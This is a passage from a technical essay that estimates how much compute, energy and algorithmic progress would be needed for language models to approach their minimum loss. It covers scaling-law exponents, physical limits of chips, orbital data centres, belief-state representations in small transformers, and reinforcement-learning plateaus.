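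But better use of parameters can raise k only so far, because k = αβ/(α + β) is always smaller than both the model-size exponent α and the data exponent β. With β at its fitted value of 0.366, k would stay below 0.366 however large α became. Raising k to 0.25 through α alone would require α to be 0.79, more than twice its fitted value (own calculations).

Data selection could raise β. As a random sample grows, more of its text repeats what the model has already learned. If developers could rank examples by how much they would teach the model, they could drop the redundant ones. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Sorscher and colleagues that, with the right ranking, the loss can fall exponentially with data, faster than any power law. That would remove the main obstacle to small gaps. In practice, the gains have been modest. Gundlach and colleagues report a claimed tenfold saving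 for one filtered collection, while most older web collections are within a factor of three of one another. Selection also uses up a limited stock of text, and Patel and Han suspect that large models benefit less from strict filtering because they have room to learn from poor text too.

### Testing two methods side by side

In most tests, better optimizers lower the constant in the scaling law but don't change the exponent. In *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026), AdamW, Muon and a variant of Muon all had exponents of about 0.05. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the exponents for large runs were between 0.029 and 0.030 for every optimizer tested. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) compares five optimizers and gets tighter, more stable fits when they all share the same exponents.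 The 0.05 figure comes from a fit with no term for the minimum loss, which hides differences in slope because much of the total loss never changes. Still, these studies show little sign of the large effect that Ramani and Jain saw in their simple network. Ramani and Jain also cite a study in which Muon's advantage shrank from about 1.4-fold to 1.1-fold as models grew to 1.2 billion parameters.

The evidence on how much compute mixture-of-experts models save is mixed. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026), models with eight experts had a lower loss than ordinary models for the same compute. Gundlach and colleagues treat the saving as a constant factor of two, while Chen and colleagues cite work that predicts it grows with the compute budget. The forecast of a 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP run in 2031 assumes a sixfold saving for models that use a thirtieth of their parameters at a time.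 A sixfold saving would cut the gap of the 2030 run from 0.016 to 0.012 (own calculation), but mixture-of-experts models also need more text.

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, September 2026) provides the clearest evidence that developers can raise the exponent. The team tuned eight versions of the transformer separately and trained each with budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. The best version starts training with fewer layers, then copies some of them partway through and trains the copies separately. It reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.30 at 10^18 FLOP and 1.55 at 10^20. Making the model deeper from the start reduced it by a factor of 1.08 at every budget.

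Chen and colleagues think growth helps because a network can't use all its layers early in training, and larger models leave more layers unused. They then trained a growing model on a different text collection, with eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Its loss was slightly lower than predicted, and the saving rose to 1.8-fold. They project a 2.7-fold saving at 10^25 FLOP.

A saving that grows this slowly corresponds to an exponent only 4% to 5% higher. If the trend continued and applied to the baseline, k would rise from 0.178 to about 0.187. Reaching the 0.001 target would then take about 1.4 × 10^35 FLOP, a ninth of the original figure but still 700,000 times the 2030 budget (own calculations).

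Earlier studies may have missed similar effects. When Chen and colleagues gave one of the new designs the ordinary transformer's settings, its advantage in the exponent disappeared. Qiu and colleagues found a sensitive test for such problems. They subtract the floor from the loss curves of models of different sizes and rescale them. The curves then nearly coincide if the settings scale properly and separate if they don't, even when the final losses of small models look the same.

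### What a steeper curve would be worth

The switch from LSTMs to transformers raised the exponent by about 40% in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. Another improvement of that size would raise k from 0.178 to about 0.25, and two would raise it to about 0.35 (own calculations).

Suppose that a new method has one of these exponents and leaves the same gap as the baseline at 10^24 FLOP, which is 2,709 × (10^24)^(−0.178) ≈ 0.142 nats. To reach 0.001, the gap has to shrink 142-fold, which takes 142^(1/k) times as much compute:

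- With k = 0.178, the factor is 1.2 × 10^12, so the run takes 1.2 × 10^36 FLOP.
- With k = 0.25, it is 142^4 ≈ 4.1 × 10^8, so the run takes 4.1 × 10^32 FLOP.
- With k = 0.35, it is 142^2.86 ≈ 1.4 × 10^6, so the run takes 1.4 × 10^30 FLOP.

The same method gives the compute for the other targets (own calculations):

| Exponent k | Compute for 0.01 | Compute for 0.001 | Compute for 0.00002 | Gap at 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
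|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.178 | 3.0 × 10^30 | 1.2 × 10^36 | 4.1 × 10^45 | 0.016 |
| 0.25 | 4.1 × 10^28 | 4.1 × 10^32 | 2.6 × 10^39 | 0.0067 |
| 0.35 | 2.0 × 10^27 | 1.4 × 10^30 | 1.0 × 10^35 | 0.0020 |

With k at 0.35, the 0.001 target takes only seven times the 2030 budget. To reach the three targets within that budget, k would have to be at least 0.22, 0.41 and 0.73 respectively. Getting k to 0.41 would mean raising both α and β, for example to about 0.8 each (own calculations). These calculations assume that developers can find enough text to match the compute.

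### Could AI systems find better methods faster?

The estimates of progress above cover methods from 2025 and earlier, so they don't show how much AI systems doing research would add. People have tried to measure how much past research effort improved efficiency. If doubling all the research ever done doubles efficiency, the *returns* are 1. AI systems that improve their own training could produce accelerating progress if returns are above 1, but the process would gradually die out if they are below 1. According to Epoch AI, the estimates are very uncertain and lie on both sides of 1.

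Those estimates rely on the threefold rate. Ho argues that a tenfold rate would raise them several-fold, but that they are also too high because they credit researchers with savings that came from larger training runs. Ho forecasts that compute shortages will probably prevent runaway progress, with perhaps a 15% chance that methods improve by five orders of magnitude in a year. Even an improvement that large would only reduce the gap of the 2030 run to 0.002 (own calculation, assuming that the improvement lowers the constant).

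Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) forecasts that data shortages would slow an AI-driven acceleration but not stop it. One shortage it considers, of records of people doing their jobs, has little to do with the loss on web text. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could improve training text simply by trying many versions and measuring the results. That would speed up the kind of progress that raises test scores.

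Finding a steeper curve is harder, because its advantage may be small in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would slow the discovery of such methods as well as their use. But Chen and colleagues detected a difference of about 4% in the exponent with runs of at most 10^20 FLOP. The compute of one 10^27 FLOP run would be enough for 10 million runs of that size (own calculation), so automated researchers could test many ideas. They would then have to check which ones still work at large scale. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

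## What could physics allow after 2030?

With chips near the physical limit of today's technology, two hours of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would provide enough energy to train a neural network to within 0.001 nats of its minimum loss. Reaching the target of 0.00002 nats would take about 760,000 years of that sunlight, or three hours of the Sun's entire output (own calculations on the replicated fit). Nobody plans anything near that scale. The largest scheme for data centres in space would draw about 120 GW, less than 4% of the electricity the world generates now.

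### The limit of ordinary chips

Nearly all processors use *CMOS* transistors, tiny switches that represent a 0 or a 1 as electric charge. The number of operations that computers get from a joule doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000, and has doubled about every 2.7 years since. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far this can go. They looked at operations on 4-bit numbers, which take the least energy, and counted two costs:

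energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors. Only about 10% of them switch at a time, so an operation takes at least 30 switches, and control logic could raise that to 3,000. Each switch loses between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules. Each also charges at least one wire, between 12.5 and 190 nanometres long, at 0.1 to 0.6 volts. In the middle of these ranges, the switches and the wires each use a little over 5 × 10^-17 joules per operation (own calculation). Leakage, the current that escapes through idle transistors, adds almost nothing.

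Because the ranges are so wide, Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations from them. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit FLOP per joule, and the true limit could easily be five times higher or lower. The energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, because multiplying two n-bit numbers takes about n² small steps. For 16-bit numbers, the estimate is 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, about 207 times what an H100 achieves. The calculations below use 8-bit numbers, for which the estimate is 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, rounded to 10^15.

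That figure is a high estimate, because it would require all the electricity to reach the chips and the chips never to wait for data. With today's losses, it would be about a fifth as large, and every gap below would be about a third larger (own calculations).

If the leading chips keep getting 40% more efficient each year, they will be 207 times as efficient as the H100 in the late 2030s, 16 years after its 2022 release (own calculation). If efficiency then stopped improving, a developer who wanted four times as much compute each year would need four times as much electricity each year.

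The limit also sets a minimum price for compute. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10^7 joules, enough for 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Even if chips were free, the electricity for the 0.001 target would cost about $33 trillion, nearly a third of a year's world output (own calculations).

### The cost of erasing a bit

A different kind of chip might do better, but any computer that discards information has to give off heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer proposed this principle in 1961. Erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least

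E = k × T × ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The ln 2 is the entropy, in nats, of a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. At room temperature (300 kelvin), E is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is the value without the ln 2.)

One floating-point operation erases several bits. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers turns 16 bits into 8, which erases at least 8 bits, and the intermediate steps erase a few more. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) rounds this to 10 erasures, which gives a ceiling of about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, 30,000 times the CMOS figure.

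Real circuits need far more than the minimum energy for erasing a bit, for two reasons. Heat would randomly flip a switch that used only the minimum, and making it reliable takes 10 to 100 times as much energy. Practical circuits also switch many more transistors than the arithmetic requires. An H100 uses about 120 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit on each 8-bit operation. A CMOS chip at 10^15 FLOP per joule would still use about 350,000 times that minimum per FLOP (own calculations).

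*Reversible computing* could in principle use less energy than Landauer's bound by keeping enough information to run every step backwards, so that nothing is erased. Chipmakers would have to redesign their circuits substantially, and Ho and colleagues leave reversible computing out of their estimate.

### From the grid to the Sun

The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, around 50,000 times the world's average electricity generation. The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10^26 watts in all directions, two billion times more than reaches us. A year has 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP per joule a year of each gives

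- (1.7 × 10^17) × (3.16 × 10^7) × 10^15 ≈ 5.4 × 10^39 FLOP for the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and
- (3.8 × 10^26) × (3.16 × 10^7) × 10^15 ≈ 1.2 × 10^49 FLOP for the whole Sun.

The table shows the gap that a run would leave if it used each energy source for a year (own calculations). The first row uses an International Energy Agency estimate, reported by Michigan Public (2026), that all data centres together will consume nearly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by the end of the decade. The third row assumes solar panels that convert 20% of the light they catch.

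| Energy used for one year | Joules | FLOP | Gap, replicated fit | Gap, original fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres around 2030 | 3.6 × 10^18 | 3.6 × 10^33 | 0.0028 | 0.0068 |
| Present world electricity | 1.1 × 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^35 | 0.0015 | 0.0040 |
| Panels catching 1% of the Earth's sunlight | 1.1 × 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^37 | 0.0007 | 0.0020 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 5.4 × 10^24 | 5.4 × 10^39 | 0.0002 | 0.0008 |
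| The Sun's whole output | 1.2 × 10^34 | 1.2 × 10^49 | 0.000005 | 0.000027 |

The 0.001 target would take 11 years of present world electricity on the replicated fit, or 41 days with the panels. On the original fit, it would take two months of all the Earth's sunlight. The 0.00002 target could not be reached on Earth on either fit. With the Sun's entire output, it would take three hours on the replicated fit and seven years on the original one (own calculations).

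Chips at Landauer's bound would do 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, reaching the 0.001 target would take about three hours of the world's present electricity supply on the replicated fit and three to four months on the original. The 0.00002 target would still take 25 years of all the sunlight reaching Earth on the replicated fit (own calculations).

Besides energy, the 0.001 target needs about 4,000 times the world's effective stock of text. With networks and batch sizes like today's, delays between chips would stretch that run to about 390 years. By the same rule, the 0.00002 run would take about 900 million years (own calculation).

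This problem would be worse for chips spread around the Sun. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, chips on opposite sides would be 300 million kilometres apart, which light takes about 1,000 seconds to cross. They could all exchange updates only about 32,000 times a year (own calculation), compared with 233 million times in Epoch AI's largest possible run for 2030.

The loss curve is also much less reliable here than the physics, because the calculation for the 0.00002 target extends the curve nearly 23 orders of magnitude beyond the training runs it is based on.

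### A forecast without dates

Few published forecasts of compute go beyond the early 2030s. Forethought's essay, which it describes as a rough research note, estimates how much room is left before physical limits and sets aside human constraints such as regulation. It finds:

- *Chip technology:* about 2 orders of magnitude within the current paradigm, based on the estimate by Ho and colleagues, and about 6 in total up to Landauer's bound.
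- *Chip production:* about 5 orders of magnitude on Earth. AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought thinks that this share could grow 100-fold and that solar power could raise the economy's energy supply 3,000-fold. Capturing all the Sun's output would add another 9.
- *Software:* about 12 orders of magnitude, possibly more.

The largest training run of 2025 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Scaled up by the physical gains, it would reach 5 × 10^33 FLOP with CMOS chips and energy captured on Earth, leaving a gap of 0.0027 nats above the minimum loss. Chips at Landauer's bound would raise the run to 5 × 10^37 FLOP and reduce the gap to 0.0005 nats. Using the Sun's entire output as well would raise it to 5 × 10^46 FLOP and reduce the gap to 0.000013 nats (own calculations on the replicated fit). These runs are smaller than the energy budgets would allow because the calculations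 keep one run's share of the world's AI chips as small as it is today.

The software figure matters most, because 12 orders of magnitude of effective compute would cut the gap of the 2030 run from 0.016 to about 0.0001 nats with no extra hardware (own calculation). It's also the least certain. Forethought starts from an estimate that a person learns everything they know with about 10^24 FLOP, 100,000 times less than it expected for GPT-6, and then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for better data and better algorithms than the brain's. But human learning is weak evidence that a network could get within 0.0001 nats of the minimum with so little compute, because people don't learn to give accurate probabilities for every word on the web.

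Forethought gives no dates for any of this. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year from 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, by 2047 it would need a full year of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and by 2063 a full year of the Sun's output (own calculations, at 10^15 FLOP per joule). This growth has to end within about two decades of 2030 unless chips go beyond CMOS or leave the Earth.

### Data centres in orbit

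Several companies want to put computers in space, in orbits that are always in sunlight. Philip Johnston, the head of one such company, Starcloud, told Michigan Public that developers are running out of places on Earth to build new power plants. Google and Blue Origin also have projects, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has the biggest plan. It bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026. *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (Griessel, 2026) reports that SpaceX asked the US communications regulator in January for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. About 14,000 active satellites orbit the Earth now, according to Scientific American. The first satellite model, AI1, would supply an average of 120 kilowatts for computing, so a million of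 them would supply the 120 GW.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a June document for investors, argues that solar panels in space can produce more than five times as much energy per unit of area as panels on the ground. Its example of a computing task suited to space is running AI models for users, rather than training them.

If SpaceX used the whole constellation for training, it would do about 9.5 × 10^30 FLOP a year at the efficiency that forecasters expect around 2030. At that rate, reaching the 0.01 target would take four months, but reaching the 0.001 target would take about 130,000 years. Even with chips at the CMOS limit, the 0.001 target would take over 300 years (own calculations on the replicated fit).

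The constellation is still only a plan. In its June filing, SpaceX expected the first AI satellites "as early as 2028". In September, its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, moved that to 2027, and on its *STARMIND* page the company promises thousands of satellites, starting as soon as late 2027. It is building a factory for them in Bastrop, Texas. The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reports that the company also warned investors that computing in orbit "may not achieve commercial viability". American law requires such warnings, so they're weak evidence of what the company expects.

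Heat is the best-known technical objection to data centres in space. On Earth, air or water carries it away, but in a vacuum it can leave only as radiation, as Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026) explains. A surface at 300 kelvin radiates about 460 watts per square metre, so radiating 120 kilowatts takes a panel of about 130 square metres that radiates from both sides, even if it absorbs no heat from the Sun or the Earth (own calculation).

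Such panels are hard to make light. Radiators from the era of the International Space Station shed about 13 watts per kilogram, so an AI1 satellite would need 9 tons of them, while SpaceX's published ratio of 70 kilowatts per ton implies that the whole satellite weighs only about 2 tons (own calculations). Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* estimates that carbon-fibre panels with special coatings could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, which would cut the radiators' weight to between 330 and 700 kilograms. Companies have built prototypes of the material, but nobody has flown such a radiator at the required size. Musk dismisses the problem and points to SpaceX's experience with 10,000 communications satellites.

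Launches could be harder to scale. If each rocket carries 100 tons, putting up a million 2-ton satellites takes about 20,000 flights. According to Scientific American, the chips would need replacing every five to six years, so maintaining the constellation would take about ten launches a day (own calculations). Forethought thinks SpaceX's Starship rocket could reach the necessary cost and frequency in three to five years. The research firm Gartner, quoted by IBM, is much more doubtful and thinks practical uses won't arrive "for decades, if ever".

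Forethought expects that by then the bottleneck may be chips rather than rockets. SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, also run by Musk, want to make their own chips at a plant called Terafab, with a long-term goal of one terawatt of computing hardware a year. The project broke ground in Grimes County, Texas, in early December 2026, with a first phase costing more than $16.8 billion (Graves, 2026, *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance*). The total could reach $119 billion, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk’s giant Texas chip factory just got a $16.8 billion commitment*.

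If chips last five years, installing a terawatt of capacity a year would eventually keep 5 terawatts running, about one and a half times the world's present electricity supply. At the CMOS limit, this capacity would reach the 0.001 target in about eight years on the replicated fit and about 5,600 years on the original fit. But at today's price of $38 billion per gigawatt of data centre, installing a terawatt a year would cost $38 trillion a year, a third of world output (own calculations).

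## Where have trained networks already come close to the best possible result?

On artificial data, small networks have come within one or two thousandths of a nat per token of the lowest possible loss. Researchers know this minimum because they write the rules that generate the data and can compute its entropy. Inside such networks, they have usually found the structure that the theory of optimal prediction describes. But a rough version of that structure forms long before the loss nears its minimum, and networks that have it don't always predict well. In reinforcement learning, scores often level off, but the level depends on the model and training method and can be far below the best possible score.

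### A process with three hidden states

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known case, a small transformer trained on sequences from a *hidden Markov model*. This is a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a symbol at each step. The one used in the paper, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its state 90% of the time and otherwise moves to one of the other two. It then emits the symbol that matches its new state 85% of the time, and each of the other symbols 7.5% of the time.

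The best predictor tracks a *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given all the symbols so far. After the single symbol A, state A has a probability of 85%. After AB, state B is the most likely at 59%, with state A at 36%. After AAB, state A is ahead again with 54%, against 42% for state B (own calculations). AB and AAB both end in AB, so a predictor that looks only at the last two symbols misses this difference.

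The network had four layers and about 140,000 parameters. Shai and colleagues trained it on 64 million fresh sequences of ten symbols, which takes about 5 × 10^14 FLOP, or roughly one second on an H100 (own calculations). They then fitted a linear formula that turns the network's internal activations into the three probabilities of the belief state. Its mean squared error was 0.0004, so it was typically off by about two percentage points. The true beliefs form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle, and the beliefs read from the network formed nearly the same one. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence.

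This evidence is weaker than it looks. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that in Mess3 the beliefs follow directly from the next-symbol probabilities. The probability that the next symbol is A equals 0.114 + 0.659 × the current probability of state A. By Pinsker's inequality, a loss within 0.001 nats of the minimum limits the average error in each belief to √0.0005 / 0.659 ≈ 0.034 (own calculations). Any network with a loss that low contains the beliefs, at least in its output.

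The Random-Random-XOR process gave a better test. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they don't, and repeats. The predictor has to work out where it is in the cycle, which gives 36 possible belief states. Many of these lead to the same prediction for the next bit and differ only in what they imply for later ones. The trained network still represented them separately. Distances between its internal representations closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95), but poorly matched distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). The full pattern appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all the layers.

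A transformer processes all the symbols in a sequence in parallel, so it can't update a belief one symbol at a time. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* that the attention step instead computes how far each past symbol alone would shift the belief, then adds up the shifts, with less weight on older symbols. For the sequence AB, this gives 51% for state A, 63% for state B and −14% for state C (own calculation from their formula). These add up to 100% but can't be probabilities, because one is negative. The next part of the network corrects them, and its output matches the true beliefs.

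### Does the structure appear before the gap closes?

In Mess3, the structure and the loss improve together. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) trained 16 networks of the same design for ten times as long. The gap to the minimum loss and the error in the beliefs both fell roughly as power laws, and the structure never appeared suddenly. This fits the process, in which a smaller gap requires more accurate beliefs.

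One network, which Farrugia-Roberts trained for 100 million steps, was an exception. Its belief error stopped falling, rose again and then seemed to level off. A transformer of limited size can't represent the exact beliefs, so Farrugia-Roberts suggests, as a possible explanation, that it may settle on an approximation. If this is right, more training would bring the network closer to its best approximation but slightly further from the structure that the theory describes.

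Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, found a case in which structure clearly came first. They ran five small hidden processes side by side and merged their outputs into one of 432 possible tokens. A predictor needs 3^5 − 1 = 242 numbers to track the five processes together, or 5 × 2 = 10 to track them separately. The network saw only the merged tokens, but after training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variation in its activations.

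They then replaced some tokens with random ones. This makes the beliefs about the five processes depend on one another, so tracking them separately loses information. The networks' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and only later expanded to recover the lost information. So a network can have a usable model of the process behind its data while its loss is well above the minimum. No selection theorem explains this, because the network isn't close to optimal yet. Ordinary training seems to favour compact descriptions, even slightly wrong ones.

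### Working out the rules from the context

The networks in these experiments could learn the process during training. In a harder task, the rules change with every sequence, so the network has to infer them from what it has read so far. The best possible predictor starts with the probability of each set of rules, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every token, and averages the predictions of all the sets, weighted by their probabilities. Its loss is the minimum for the task.

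Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) tested transformers on secret codes that each pair 20 symbols with 20 others in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*. Each pair the network sees rules out one option for the rest, so after 15 pairs the best prediction gives each of the 5 remaining symbols a probability of 20%. The network couldn't memorize every code, because there are about 2.4 × 10^18 and the training set had 100,000. On new symbols, a transformer with 2.7 million parameters had a gap of 0.0008 nats. The gap was 0.0001 nats on hidden Markov models with newly drawn probabilities, which the network was given at the start of each sequence.

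These gaps are probably slightly understated. Agarwal and colleagues also report the average total variation distance from the best predictor, which is 0.027 for the code and 0.018 for the hidden Markov models. By Pinsker's inequality, these distances imply gaps of at least 0.0015 and 0.0006 nats (own calculations). Unless the gaps and distances were averaged over different predictions, the true gaps are around 0.001 nats.

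Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested tasks with more to discover. In one of them, each of 16 labels stands for a pair of symbols, and the two halves of the pair follow independent processes. The pairing is secret and changes with every sequence. A predictor that ignores it has to learn a 16-by-16 table of probabilities, while one that finds it needs only a 2-by-2 table and an 8-by-8 table. The table shows the gaps after 1,024 tokens, converted from bits (own calculations):

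| Predictor | Gap to the best possible predictor (nats) |
|---|---|
| Standard predictor that ignores the pairing | 0.060 |
| Transformers with 2 layers | 0.066 and 0.073 |
| Transformers with 8 layers and more training | 0.0013 and 0.0017 |

The two-layer transformers, at 0.07 nats above the minimum loss, did no better than the predictor that ignores the pairing. The eight-layer ones, at 0.0015 nats above it, must have used most of the hidden structure, since ignoring it raises the loss by 0.06 nats. Here the loss alone is enough to tell which networks use the structure.

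Even a tiny gap doesn't guarantee a small gap on other data. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on a similar task in which the pairing was always the same, then scrambled the labels without warning. In the harder of two versions, the loss stayed 2.309 bits (1.6 nats) above that of a predictor that knew the new rules. The best possible predictor for the original task did almost as badly, at 2.299 bits, because it assumed the old pairing.

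### Good predictions without the expected structure

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, looked inside a one-layer transformer they had trained on a single hidden Markov model with three states. Its attention fell mostly on a few recent symbols, and its output closely matched a sum of the last eight symbols with fixed weights. That formula does not update beliefs step by step.

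Predicting from only the last few symbols adds very little to the loss when old symbols soon stop mattering. On Mess3, the best predictor that uses only the last symbol has a loss of 0.858 nats. With the last two it reaches 0.813, and with the last three 0.798. Each extra symbol lowers the loss by about a third as much as the one before, and at that rate a window of eight symbols would come within about 0.0001 nats of the minimum (own calculations). So a network with a gap of 0.0001 nats could be updating a belief or just using a short window.

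A transformer can predict optimally without representing belief states linearly. Shai and colleagues' 2024 paper cites one that someone built by hand to predict Random-Random-XOR optimally. It has to contain the information in the belief states, but no linear formula recovers them from its activations. The linear layout in trained networks therefore comes from training.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of simulated orbits. It predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all nonsensical. For a network given the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every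 time.

This doesn't show that a near-optimal network can lack a world model, for two reasons. First, an R² of 0.9999 still allows errors of up to 1% of the spread in positions. If the spread were five times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, an error of that size would span about 3.5 of the bins into which Vafa and colleagues divided space, and the loss could still be more than 2 nats above the minimum (own calculation). Second, a planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, while the force on it does, so a perfect predictor of orbits could ignore the mass and be unable to work out the force. That doesn't explain why three of the five formulas also left out the planet's distance. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, calls the reason for the failure unclear.

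Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on a walk along a line of five positions, where each move is left, right or stay, and the walker can't step off either end. The networks' top prediction was always a legal move. This is a much weaker standard than low loss, because "stay" is always legal and a network could meet the standard without tracking the position. Ignoring the position raises the loss to about 0.12 nats per move above the minimum (own calculation), so a network within 0.01 nats of the minimum would have to detect the ends of the line most of the time. When Vafa and colleagues retrained the transformer on small new tasks that depended only on the position, it scored just 0.48 out of 1 for treating sequences that end in the same position alike.

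### Plateaus in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning rewards success at tasks, so its curves track a score instead of a loss on text. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) measures the share of attempts that succeed on 1,000 problems the model didn't train on. It fits this pass rate r to the compute C with an S-shaped curve:

r(C) = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

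Here r₀ is the starting level, A is the plateau, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If r₀ is 20%, A is 60% and B is 1, the pass rate is 40% at C_mid, 56% at nine times that compute and 59.6% at 99 times (own calculations).

Far beyond C_mid, the distance to the plateau shrinks as C^(−B), again a power law. With B = 1, ten times the compute cuts this distance tenfold, so plateaus can come early. In pretraining, cutting the gap tenfold takes 406,000 times the compute. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) reports that the whole study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. If each GPU was as fast as an H100, that is about 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the largest training run of 2026 (own calculation).

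But A is the highest pass rate on the curve for one model trained with one method. If every problem has a correct answer, the best possible pass rate is 100%, so a model that levels off at 60% is still 40 percentage points short. The survey reports that a larger mixture-of-experts model matched and then passed a model with 8 billion parameters using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The smaller model's curve could therefore have levelled off well below what was possible.

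Pretraining has a similar plateau. On the replicated fit, a model of Chinchilla's size trained on unlimited text would level off about 0.08 nats above the fitted floor E, because the term for model size would remain (own calculation). E excludes that term because it is extrapolated to arbitrarily large models. The reinforcement learning curve keeps the model fixed, so its plateau includes every limit of that model.

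Some of those limits come from the training signal. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and gets 16 tries in training, the chance that any of them succeeds is about 0.16% (own calculation). Training then gives almost no signal for improving on that problem, and the model's score on it can stay near zero while the average across problems looks stable.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives an S-shaped curve from a simplified model of training and finds that the curve approximates the reward only over a limited range of compute. The plateau of the fitted curve may therefore differ from the reward that the same training method would eventually reach.

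None of these results reaches the low regret that the theorems about agents require. A plateau of 60% could mean an average regret of 0.4, while Nayebi's average-case bound is informative only when regret is at most a few percent. The test problems also resemble the training problems, so the plateau doesn't show how well the model would do on other goals.

### What natural text lacks

Mess3 has three symbols, so it allows only 3^10 = 59,049 different ten-symbol sequences. With 64 million training sequences, Shai and colleagues' network saw each of them about 1,000 times on average. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 ten-token sequences (own calculations), so most long passages in a training set occur once. The secret-code experiment shows that networks can handle sequences they have never seen, but its rule was simple and applied to every sequence, whereas text has a huge number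 of rules, many of them rare.

The artificial processes can also generate unlimited training data. Every batch in the Mess3 experiments was new, so the part of the gap due to limited data could keep shrinking. Language models, by contrast, have a finite stock of good text to train on.

The biggest difference from natural language may be that the entropy of these tasks is known. Agarwal and colleagues point out that natural language has no true posterior to compare a model with, and the standard error of the fitted minimum loss is about 20 times the gaps that the eight-layer networks reached.

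Language also has far more hidden states. Tracking twenty independent processes with three states each would take 3.5 billion numbers if they were tracked together, but 40 if they were tracked separately (own calculations). Shai and colleagues (2024) note that the belief states for language, or even for a realistic board game, would need more dimensions than the network has, so the network would have to compress them. If the parts of the world that a text describes depend on one another, this compression loses information, which adds to the gap to the minimum loss.

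Some of the structure appears in ordinary language models. Balcells and colleagues gave six open language models prompts of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov models, most of which they had designed for the study. A linear formula recovered the belief states from the language models' activations with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99. When the team changed the activations to represent a different belief, the predictions changed to match. The language models had trained on ordinary text and were far from the minimum loss on it. The predictions of Qwen3.5-9B, the model the paper examines most closely, were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses only the last three to five symbols, although its activations held enough information to do better. Balcells and colleagues had chosen the 40 processes partly because the language models could already predict them well.
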